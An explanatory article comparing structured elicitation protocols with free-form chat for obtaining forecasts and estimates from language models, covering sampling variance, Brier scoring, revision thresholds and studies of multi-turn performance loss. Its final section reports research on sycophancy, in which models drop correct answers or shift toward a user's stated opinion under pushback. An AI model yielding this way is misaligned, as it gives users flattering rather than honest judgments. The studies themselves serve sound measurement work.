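# Structured elicitation protocols and free-form chat as ways to get judgments from language models

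## Judgments, protocols and how to score them

Structured elicitation and free-form chat are two ways of getting a judgment from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A judgment is an estimate, a probability or a recommendation on a question whose answer can't be looked up. In free-form chat, the user decides each message based on the last reply. Structured elicitation follows a protocol, which is a procedure fixed in advance for asking for, recording, revising and combining judgments.

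Suppose an official wants to know the chance that a particular hospital will suffer a successful ransomware attack this year, in which criminals lock its computer systems and demand payment. The official asks a chatbot, which answers 12%. The official thinks this is high and mentions that the hospital has just introduced two-step logins, and the chatbot lowers its estimate to 7%. When the official asks about the hospital's ageing scanners, the chatbot raises it to 10%. The official stops when satisfied or out of time, and puts the last number in the report.

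Alternatively, the official's staff write the question down once, with an end date and a definition of "successful". They attach two pages on the hospital's defences and send the same text to ten fresh instances of the model, none of which can see the others' answers. They take the median and file all ten replies.

Records give only part of the answer to such a question. McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, counted 163 attacked hospitals among 4,531 in the United States between 2016 and 2021. That is about 3.6% over six years, or 0.6% a year if the attacks were evenly spread. But yearly attacks on US health care organisations more than doubled over the period, and the data stop in 2021. The paper's figures also imply different rates for rural and urban hospitals, roughly 2% and 5% over the six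 years. Someone still has to judge which group this hospital resembles and how much has changed since 2021.

The fixed procedure is not necessarily better. The two-step logins were evidence, and the ten instances would have missed them if the staff had left them out of the summary. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, design their experiment around this problem. They follow a result by Ao and colleagues that if two procedures differ in both structure and the information they supply, nobody can attribute a difference in performance to the structure. A fair comparison of chat with a protocol therefore gives both the same facts.

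### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses the longer text for the next step. One complete answer is called a sample. Asking again gives another sample, which may differ.

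At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company's researchers traced the differences to how busy the server was. The number of requests it handles together changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding.

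The probabilities also depend on the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers, including earlier turns (a turn is one message and its reply). By the official's third message, the context holds two earlier estimates and an objection to the first. The ten fresh instances produce ten draws from one distribution, but the three numbers in the chat are single draws from three different distributions, so the official can learn very little from their spread about how uncertain any one of them is.

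Asking for several numbers in one reply does not avoid this problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model read a sketch of a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that this person was both a long-distance truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Asked for one estimate, it gave 2%. Asked in a separate call for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. The model wrote each estimate after the first with the earlier ones in its context, so Jhang treats the five as interdependent.

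### Random variation and systematic error

Suppose the right figure for the hospital is 3%, and the model's answers average 7% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If *B* is the distance between the model's average and the truth, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of independent answers, the mean squared error of their average is

*B*² + *s*²/*n*.

With one answer, the mean squared error is 16 + 16 = 32, a typical error of 5.7 points. With ten answers, it is 17.6, or 4.2 points. A thousand answers would still leave an error of about 4 points, because averaging reduces only the random part.

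What counts as random depends on what varies between the answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which sets out a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, divides the variance in answers into parts due to token sampling, wording, choice of model, change over time and interactions between these. Repeating a single prompt averages out only the sampling part, and the part due to wording can be larger. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models that grade other models' work, found that rewording the instructions changed verdicts more than the grader's own noise did. Close agreement among ten identical calls may therefore make a judgment look more reliable than it is.

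In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how much of a model's inconsistency goes away with rewording. The test relies on the rule that an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible background condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. Potash asked seven recent models for the overall probability and for the probabilities needed to calculate the average, all in separate calls. He measured the gap between the two results in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points.

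GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and their gaps varied about equally when Potash reworded the questions. But GLM's gaps varied around a value near zero, with a persistent gap estimated at 0.11 that could be zero, while Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28. Averaging over several samples would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models for bias toward good or bad outcomes and found that 14 were too optimistic and two too pessimistic. When the scenario stated the relevant probability, the models repeated it and the bias disappeared. This suggests including known rates, such as those for hospital attacks, in the evidence, although repeating a stated number takes little judgment.

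### The parts of a protocol

Protocols differ a good deal in detail, but most combine some or all of five parts:

- A fixed question and fixed evidence. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found a systematic gap between human experts and language models on a ransomware scenario, and traced it to an ambiguity in the question. With the question restated, the models gave consistent estimates.
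- Independent answers. Each member of a panel, meaning a set of model instances asked the same question, answers before seeing any other answer.
- Aggregation, which combines the answers by a stated rule such as the median or a majority vote. Choosing the rule beforehand stops anyone from picking the rule that gives the number they wanted.
- Controlled revision. The protocol lays down what each member sees before revising, and how many rounds there are. A round is one pass in which every member gives or revises an answer.
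- A written record of the prompts, answers, reasons and changes, so that someone else can repeat the exercise or find out which piece of evidence mattered.

All of this comes from work with human experts, including the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. In the IDEA protocol, for example, experts give private estimates, compare them with other people's, discuss the differences, and give second private estimates, which an organiser combines arithmetically. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion and second round improved them further.

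These gains may not carry over to models, because ten instances of one model share all their training, whereas human experts have read different things and worked in different places. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends a structured process such as Delphi for anyone using simulated experts, but lists calibration against known outcomes as an unresolved challenge.

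The word "elicitation" has different meanings in statistics and AI safety. In statistics, it means expressing what an expert knows about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution (O'Hagan 2019, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities use it to mean drawing out the most a model can do, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Some of the techniques are the same, such as having several instances debate, but the aims differ. A tester looking for a model's upper limit can generate many attempts and keep the best one, but the official can't, because nobody knows which of the ten estimates is best.

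### Scoring a judgment

If a model gives a 3% probability to an attack on a hospital and the attack happens, that does not show the 3% was wrong. Scoring the model's probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. To check this, researchers sort forecasts into bins by probability and compare the probabilities in each bin with the share of its events that occurred, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Log loss is the mean negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and as with the Brier score, lower is better.

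Suppose criminals attack two of ten hospitals, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic, and three forecasters have given these probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every hospital | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 60% for the two attacked, 10% for the other eight | 0.040 | 0.186 |
| 1% for every hospital | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The first forecaster's Brier score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.160. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which hospital to protect. The second is somewhat miscalibrated in both groups, since the events given 60% all happened and those given 10% never did, but scores much better because the forecasts distinguish between the hospitals. The Murphy decomposition, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, measures these two qualities separately. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts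 separate likely from unlikely events, plus a term that depends only on how often the events occur. For the second forecaster, the score is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.04.

The overconfident third forecaster shows how the two scores differ. Going from 20% to 1% raises the Brier score by less than a quarter but nearly doubles the log loss. A forecast of 0% for a hospital that criminals then attacked would make the log loss infinite, so evaluators set a minimum probability. *RCProb* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵.

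Both scores are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) relies on this property to rank models. For the Brier score, the proof is short. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*.

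Scores should be compared on the same set of questions, because the other term, *q*(1 − *q*), is small for rare events and gives almost anyone a low score on them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite such a comparison from 2024, with scores of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models. Models have since improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports 2026 results from an ongoing forecasting test that are more consistent with parity between models and superforecasters than with a lead for either.

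We can check a forecast of whether criminals will attack a particular hospital by December once the date has passed. No outcome will reveal the chance that an attacker of a given skill gets past given defences, so Lorenz and Fritz propose testing estimates of such quantities indirectly. The same procedure should be accurate on similar, checkable quantities, and its estimates should move in the right direction when evidence is added or withheld.

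### When another turn helps

The official in the chat could always ask once more whether the model is sure, and a protocol can always add a round. Whether this pays depends on two rates. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that become right after a further turn or round. The break rate *b* is the share of right answers that become wrong. If accuracy beforehand is *a*, accuracy afterwards is

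*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The change is (1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*, so revision helps only if

*a* < *r*/(*r* + *b*).

If the repair rate *r* is 0.10 and the break rate *b* is 0.05, the threshold is two thirds. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 starts with 800 of 1,000 questions right. Revision breaks 40 of those answers and repairs 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.78. A model that starts at 0.50 loses 25 right answers and gains 50, so its accuracy rises to 0.525. The rates are the same in both cases, but the more accurate model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair.

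In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports counts that illustrate the threshold on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which gives a threshold of about 0.87. Its initial accuracy of 0.89 was above that threshold, and revision lowered it by 1.1 percentage points. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected 20.7% of its wrong answers and changed 1.4% of its right ones to wrong, for a threshold of about 0.94. Its initial accuracy of 0.86 was below the threshold, and revision raised it by 1.7 points.

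The formula holds by definition for a single turn whose results are known, but using it to predict assumes that the rates stay fixed, and they may not. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and then swapped the roles. Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions, broke 27% of its right answers, while Mistral, reading Llama's, broke 6%. Reitich concludes that the rates are properties of a particular operation on a particular set of tasks, not of a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the rates are constant from round to round, in which case accuracy eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + *b*), whatever its starting value.

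Measured rates can also mislead. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that if a scoring program cannot read a model's first answer but can read its second, the change looks like a repair even if the reasoning is no better.

The formula also weights repairing an answer and breaking one equally. If breaking an answer does λ times as much harm as repairing one does good, the threshold becomes *r*/(*r* + λ*b*). In the example above, λ = 2 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half, so the model that started at 0.50 only breaks even.

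Finally, the test works only for answers that are either right or wrong. A probability estimate of 7% is neither, so the equivalent check is whether the mean Brier score over many resolved questions is lower after revision than before.

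## Giving the evidence at once or over many turns

In the hospital example, the official mentioned the two-step logins and the ageing scanners only after the model had produced an estimate. If the official had put both facts in the first message, the model would have had the same evidence but no earlier estimate in its context. Researchers have compared the two approaches on tasks with checkable answers and found that models do considerably worse when they get the information in pieces.

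### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into "shards", short messages that each carry one piece of the information. In one instruction, a school arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.

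In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The user then adds, one message at a time, that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some of them melt. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours, and must then discard that answer.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which shard to reveal next, reworded it to suit the conversation, and revealed at most one per turn. The software checked each full answer from the model under test, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out. Models therefore had several attempts in conversation but only one with the full instruction, so the design, if anything, favoured conversation.

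The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. The team tested 15 models, ten times on each version of each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was about 90% with the full instruction and 65% over several turns. The average relative loss across all models and tasks was 39%. This figure includes captioning and summarising, where even the best models scored poorly with the full instruction. Stronger models lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better.

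Splitting an instruction into shards changes its wording as well as its timing. To separate the two effects, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the shards as a bulleted list in a single message, a condition they call CONCAT. Models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance on average, so the rewording explains little of the multi-turn loss. When the team split 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two.

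### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten repetitions to divide the loss into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is roughly its best case, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, it has perfect aptitude on that problem and the worst possible unreliability. From the full to the sharded versions, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same sharded instruction were about 50 points apart.

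Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the full instruction at once. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A difference of one token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, based on the transcripts. One is that models answer too early. In the coding and arithmetic conversations, average scores were 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Another is that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Their answers grew longer as the conversation went on, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction.

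The other two causes are that models neglect the middle of the conversation and write overly long replies. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored worse than those with the shortest. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later treat as the user's requirements.

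This evidence is weaker than the main result because the team compared conversations as they happened. The problems that models answer early may also be harder.

### Restating the information

If scattered information is the problem, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on four of the tasks. In RECAP, the user adds a final message that restates every shard. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all earlier shards in each message before adding a new one.

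| What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards listed in one message (CONCAT) | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, repeating earlier shards (SNOWBALL) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, then a full restatement (RECAP) | 66.5 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovers about half of the gap between the sharded and full versions, and SNOWBALL recovers between a fifth and a third. The last message in RECAP contains everything in the CONCAT list, but the model also has the preceding conversation in its context. GPT-4o scores 14 points lower with RECAP than with CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower.

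This is a good reason to start a new conversation instead of adding to the old one. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. The user should check the result before pasting it, because the model writes it with the same muddled conversation in its context.

### Newer models

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine more recent models in conversations where the user also changes their mind. They simulated three kinds of change: revealing a new detail, revising an earlier one, and switching to a related task. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might mention being vegan, then ask for Brooklyn instead, then ask to book a table. Each conversation contained two changes of each kind and ended with a question from an existing test, so the original answer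 key still applied.

After these six changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on questions that require searching documents, and from 86% to 80% on software repair. The software repair test had only 50 tasks, so the drop there amounts to three tasks. All nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points on the mathematics. Three models scored zero on software repair in the longer conversations, at least one of them, GPT 5.1, because it used up its allowance of 100 actions per turn.

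Gradual disclosure alone lowered GPT 5.5's mathematics score only slightly, to 96%. Switching tasks caused most of the loss in mathematics, lowering the score to 87.5%. But on the search questions, gradual disclosure alone cut the score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than all three kinds of change caused together.

Results on the original shards are also less encouraging. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2's average on four of the tasks fell from over 90% to 48.5%. The difference between the two studies may be partly due to the number of pieces, since Tack and colleagues had the user reveal only two further details. It is too early to conclude that newer models no longer have the problem.

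Tack and colleagues also tested two remedies, using GPT 5.5 and the database queries. In every turn, they either reminded the model to reread the conversation or restated the user's complete current request. Both helped, but the restatement helped more. After task switches, it raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received a single message.

Models do worse over many turns partly because they lose track of the request. When the team asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% after two task switches. Even a perfect restatement of the request did not recover all the lost accuracy, so something else in the conversation must also lower it. The loss is also larger when the task is harder. Withholding a hint about the database lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy by 3.6% in relative terms when the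 request came in a single message, and by 9.0% in conversation.

### Rival explanations

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models being unreliable in conversation, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model given an incomplete request tends to guess what a typical user would want. If the user's next message adds a fact without objecting to the guess, the model treats the guess as correct.

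They put the argument in terms of probabilities. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* the user's intention and *R* the response, then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. The first factor measures how well the model does a task once the task is clear, and the second how well it works out what the task is. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation damages only the second, and that bigger models or better training cannot repair it alone because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

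Their remedy is a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions, using five examples per task. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average to only 56.5%, so forgotten facts seem to be a small part of the problem.

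However, the claim about missing information is hard to reconcile with the experiment. By the end of a sharded conversation, the user has stated everything, and models that receive the same statements as a list do almost as well as with the original instruction. It may still be unclear whether the user accepted the model's guesses. But the mediator also removes those guesses from what the second model reads, and one of its rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Its success is therefore equally good evidence that a model's own earlier replies cause the harm.

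Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take that view in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed conversations, and it attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. One model's classification of another's errors is fairly weak evidence, but their training result is stronger. They rewarded small open models for answering in conversation as they would with all the information in one message, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on gradually revealed mathematics problems rose from 63.8% to 85.7%. This suggests that better training can close much of the gap, at least in small models, contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue.

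Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took recorded sharded conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Sharding had lowered these models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so replacing their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

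This small average combines large gains and large losses. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the deletion repaired 303 of 595 wrong answers (51%) and broke 195 of 1,329 right ones (15%). These repair and break rates put the threshold from the previous section at 0.78. Accuracy beforehand was 0.69, below that threshold, so the deletion raised overall accuracy on these tasks, by 5.6 percentage points. It raised scores by 0.223 on commands to other software but lowered them by 0.133 on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping.

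Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But most replacements changed nothing, and replacing a recent reply helped about as often as replacing an earlier one. A user who wants to rescue a conversation by deleting the harmful reply therefore has no simple way to find it.

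These experiments suggest that scattered information and the model's earlier replies both contribute to the loss. RECAP gathers the information but keeps the replies, and recovers about half of the loss. Replacing the replies while leaving the information scattered recovers about a seventh. A fresh message addresses both problems and recovers nearly all of the loss. These fractions are rough because the models and tasks differ across experiments. Unreliability seems more like a description of the loss than a separate cause.

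### From checkable answers to judgments

All these tasks have answers that a program can check or score against a reference. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the same loss on more open-ended work, so applying their result to forecasts and recommendations is an extrapolation.

In a side experiment, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate documents two sentences at a time and found no decline, because a new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact. They expect a decline when a task calls for new content, has several requirements, and can't be broken up, so that each new piece of information changes the whole answer. The hospital estimate fits the last two conditions, since every fact about the defences should change the probability. It fits the first less well, because a probability is much shorter than a program, so the model has less earlier material to carry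 forward.

Of these experiments, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) is the closest to a judgment based on documents. Handa and Azad tested ten models on 750 factual questions that require combining several facts, using software that searched a collection of documents at each turn. When the software searched on all the user's messages so far, revealing the question gradually lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average. This loss was much smaller than the one Laban and colleagues found, but it also came mostly from unreliability, which rose by 47%.

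Some of the loss came from the reworded questions retrieving worse documents. But even when both versions of a question retrieved all the supporting passages, the conversational version scored 11.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Restating the information removed the loss completely only with search methods that first pick out the names or keywords in a question. An official who relies on a chatbot with document search may therefore get a worse answer because the search finds worse documents or because the chatbot answers less well even with the right ones, and better search would fix only the first problem.

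Early answers also have to be judged differently in a forecast. "Three hours" is wrong for Jay's snowballs, but 12% may be a sound estimate given the evidence available at the time. The final estimate should match the one the model would have given with all the facts at once.

Under probability theory, the final estimate should be the same whether the evidence arrives at once or over many turns. Suppose the two-step logins halve the odds of a successful attack and the old scanners raise them by half. Starting from 12%, or odds of 0.136, the result is 0.136 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.102, a probability of about 9.3%, whichever fact comes first. The official's staff could test whether the model's estimates stay the same without waiting for the outcome. They could give all the facts in one message to ten fresh instances and one fact per turn to ten others, then compare the medians and the spread. A difference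 would show that the delivery had affected the estimate, but not which estimate was closer to the truth.

Even if the loss is smaller for judgments, it will be harder to notice. A programmer can see that a program has failed and start a new chat, whereas a bad probability looks much like a good one. The simulated users also did not argue for an answer of their own, and that kind of pressure can change a model's answers too.

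### When the user doesn't know what to include

In the sharded experiments, the simulated user had all the relevant information from the start. Real users often don't know what is relevant, as when patients leave out symptoms. A conversation can bring out the missing information. The official, for example, might never have thought of the scanners without a conversation.

In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on summarising, explaining, planning and coding tasks. The raw prompts were short requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The checklist prompts added a role or rules, some context and an answer format. The clarifying-question prompts told the model to ask three short questions before starting. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok together gave 24 answers to each kind of prompt, and evaluators scored each answer from 0 to 8.

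Checklist prompts averaged 7.50, clarifying-question prompts 6.67 and raw prompts 5.67. Checklist prompts also used the fewest tokens, because the models wrote shorter answers to them. But Claude did slightly better with clarifying questions than with the checklist. Grok gained almost nothing from asking questions and sometimes strayed from the task afterwards.

This is a small study, and the evaluators knew which kind of prompt had produced each answer. The checklist prompts also contained more information than the raw ones. The holiday request became a seven-day trip for two adults with a budget of about $2,500 and vegetarian food, and "Generate code for user input" became a request for a Python program that detects palindromes. The scores therefore reflect both the extra details and the structure, and the study can't separate their effects. No one followed up on weak answers to the raw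 prompts, although an ordinary user would.

Still, clarifying questions improved on the raw prompts, and Ghosh suggests they may help people who don't know which details to include. Such a user could combine them with the fresh prompt that Laban and colleagues recommend. The official would first ask the model which facts about a hospital's defences matter most, without asking for a probability. After finding out those facts, the official would put them all into one message in a new conversation and ask for the estimate.

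## Pushback, suggested answers and drift in long conversations

The official told the chatbot that 12% seemed high and mentioned the two-step logins. The logins are a reason to lower the estimate, but the official's opinion isn't, unless the official knows something else about the hospital. Models often move towards such opinions anyway, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

A conversation can change a model's answer in three ways without adding evidence. The user can express doubt ("Are you sure?"). The user can suggest an answer ("I'd have said 5%"). Or text, including the model's own arguments, can accumulate in the context until the model answers the original question differently.

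### Bare doubt

The best-known early test of how models respond to doubt is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023). Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, seven classification tasks such as spotting logical fallacies. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model in one of five ways. Across 67,640 conversations, the models reversed about 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

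The wording of the pushback made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but most had given more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. GPT-4 got about 88% of its first answers right, then changed 10% of those and 30% of its wrong ones. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, its accuracy would have fallen by about six points.

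Those models are now obsolete, and their successors vary widely. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with one of two short challenges. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
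| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 changed half its correct answers when challenged with a question, but far fewer when flatly contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more when contradicted than when questioned. A test with only one of these challenges would have been misleading about both models.

Results for the same model also differ between tests. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions about health, law, history and other subjects. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate of any model, while the small DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. The questions were probably easier, since about 96% of the models' first answers to the factual ones were correct.

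The tone of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed its answer. Alnasser and colleagues found an explicit apology in a third of the 32,340 replies, but 59% of the apologetic replies kept the original claim.

Models seem more likely to change an answer under pushback when their answers already vary from sample to sample. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, sampled 21 verdicts from each of ten recent models on each of 240 short moral stories. They replayed the conversations with and without a single line of pushback, to subtract the changes that happen when a model just answers again. A mildly worded challenge changed verdicts about 37 percentage points more often when the 21 samples had been split than when they had all agreed. For a mildly worded opposing opinion, the difference was 40 points. Forecasts and recommendations are often unsettled too, so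 an average over mostly easy questions probably understates the effect of pushback on them.

Even a verdict that was unanimous across samples could change under pushback. Claude Sonnet 5 judged in all 21 samples that it was acceptable to clean an open wound with water, but reversed its verdict when the user said the opposite.

The most recent of these tests, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models, including several current ones. The models received correct solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that support roofs and bridges. A simulated student insisted that each solution was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Among the problems each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50%. Across all 200 problems,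 GPT-6 Astra confirmed 96.5% of the solutions and Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5%.

A model's accuracy on the problems was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the student's insistence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The team did not also ask about the correct solutions in a neutral way, so some of these rejections may have had nothing to do with the student's insistence.

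### Suggested answers

Some tests have not separated the effect of doubting a model's answer from the effect of suggesting another one. SycEval, a test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, compared objections made before a model's answer with objections made after it. On mathematics problems, models gave in to 61.8% of the earlier objections and 56.5% of the later ones. SycEval attributed the difference to timing.

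Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed a second difference. Someone who objects before the model has answered has to name an alternative answer, while someone who objects afterward can just say that the model is wrong. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, only the early objections named an answer.

The team added the missing condition, a late objection that names an alternative answer, and tested it on three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the early objection had less influence than the late one in three of the five combinations of model and question format, the reverse of SycEval's result.

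The audit also found that a formatting instruction can affect the results. Benchmarks often tell a model to reply with only a letter so that software can grade the answer. When the team moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, the rate of giving way rose by 19 points for one model and fell by 8 for another on the same 36 questions. The sample is small and the wording also changed slightly, but a ranking of models could depend on such details.

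SycEval's high rates are still evidence that models yield to pushback, but its five-point gap can no longer be attributed to timing. Gupta and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap comes from naming an answer, because SycEval tested different models and pooled all four levels of pressure. The FlipFlop experiment had no control in which the user simply asked for the answer again, so its 46% figure includes any changes that would have happened if the user had not expressed doubt.

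Huang and Zhang's results confirm that doubt and suggestion should be measured separately. The ranking of models by response to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to a challenge that offered no verdict. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5.

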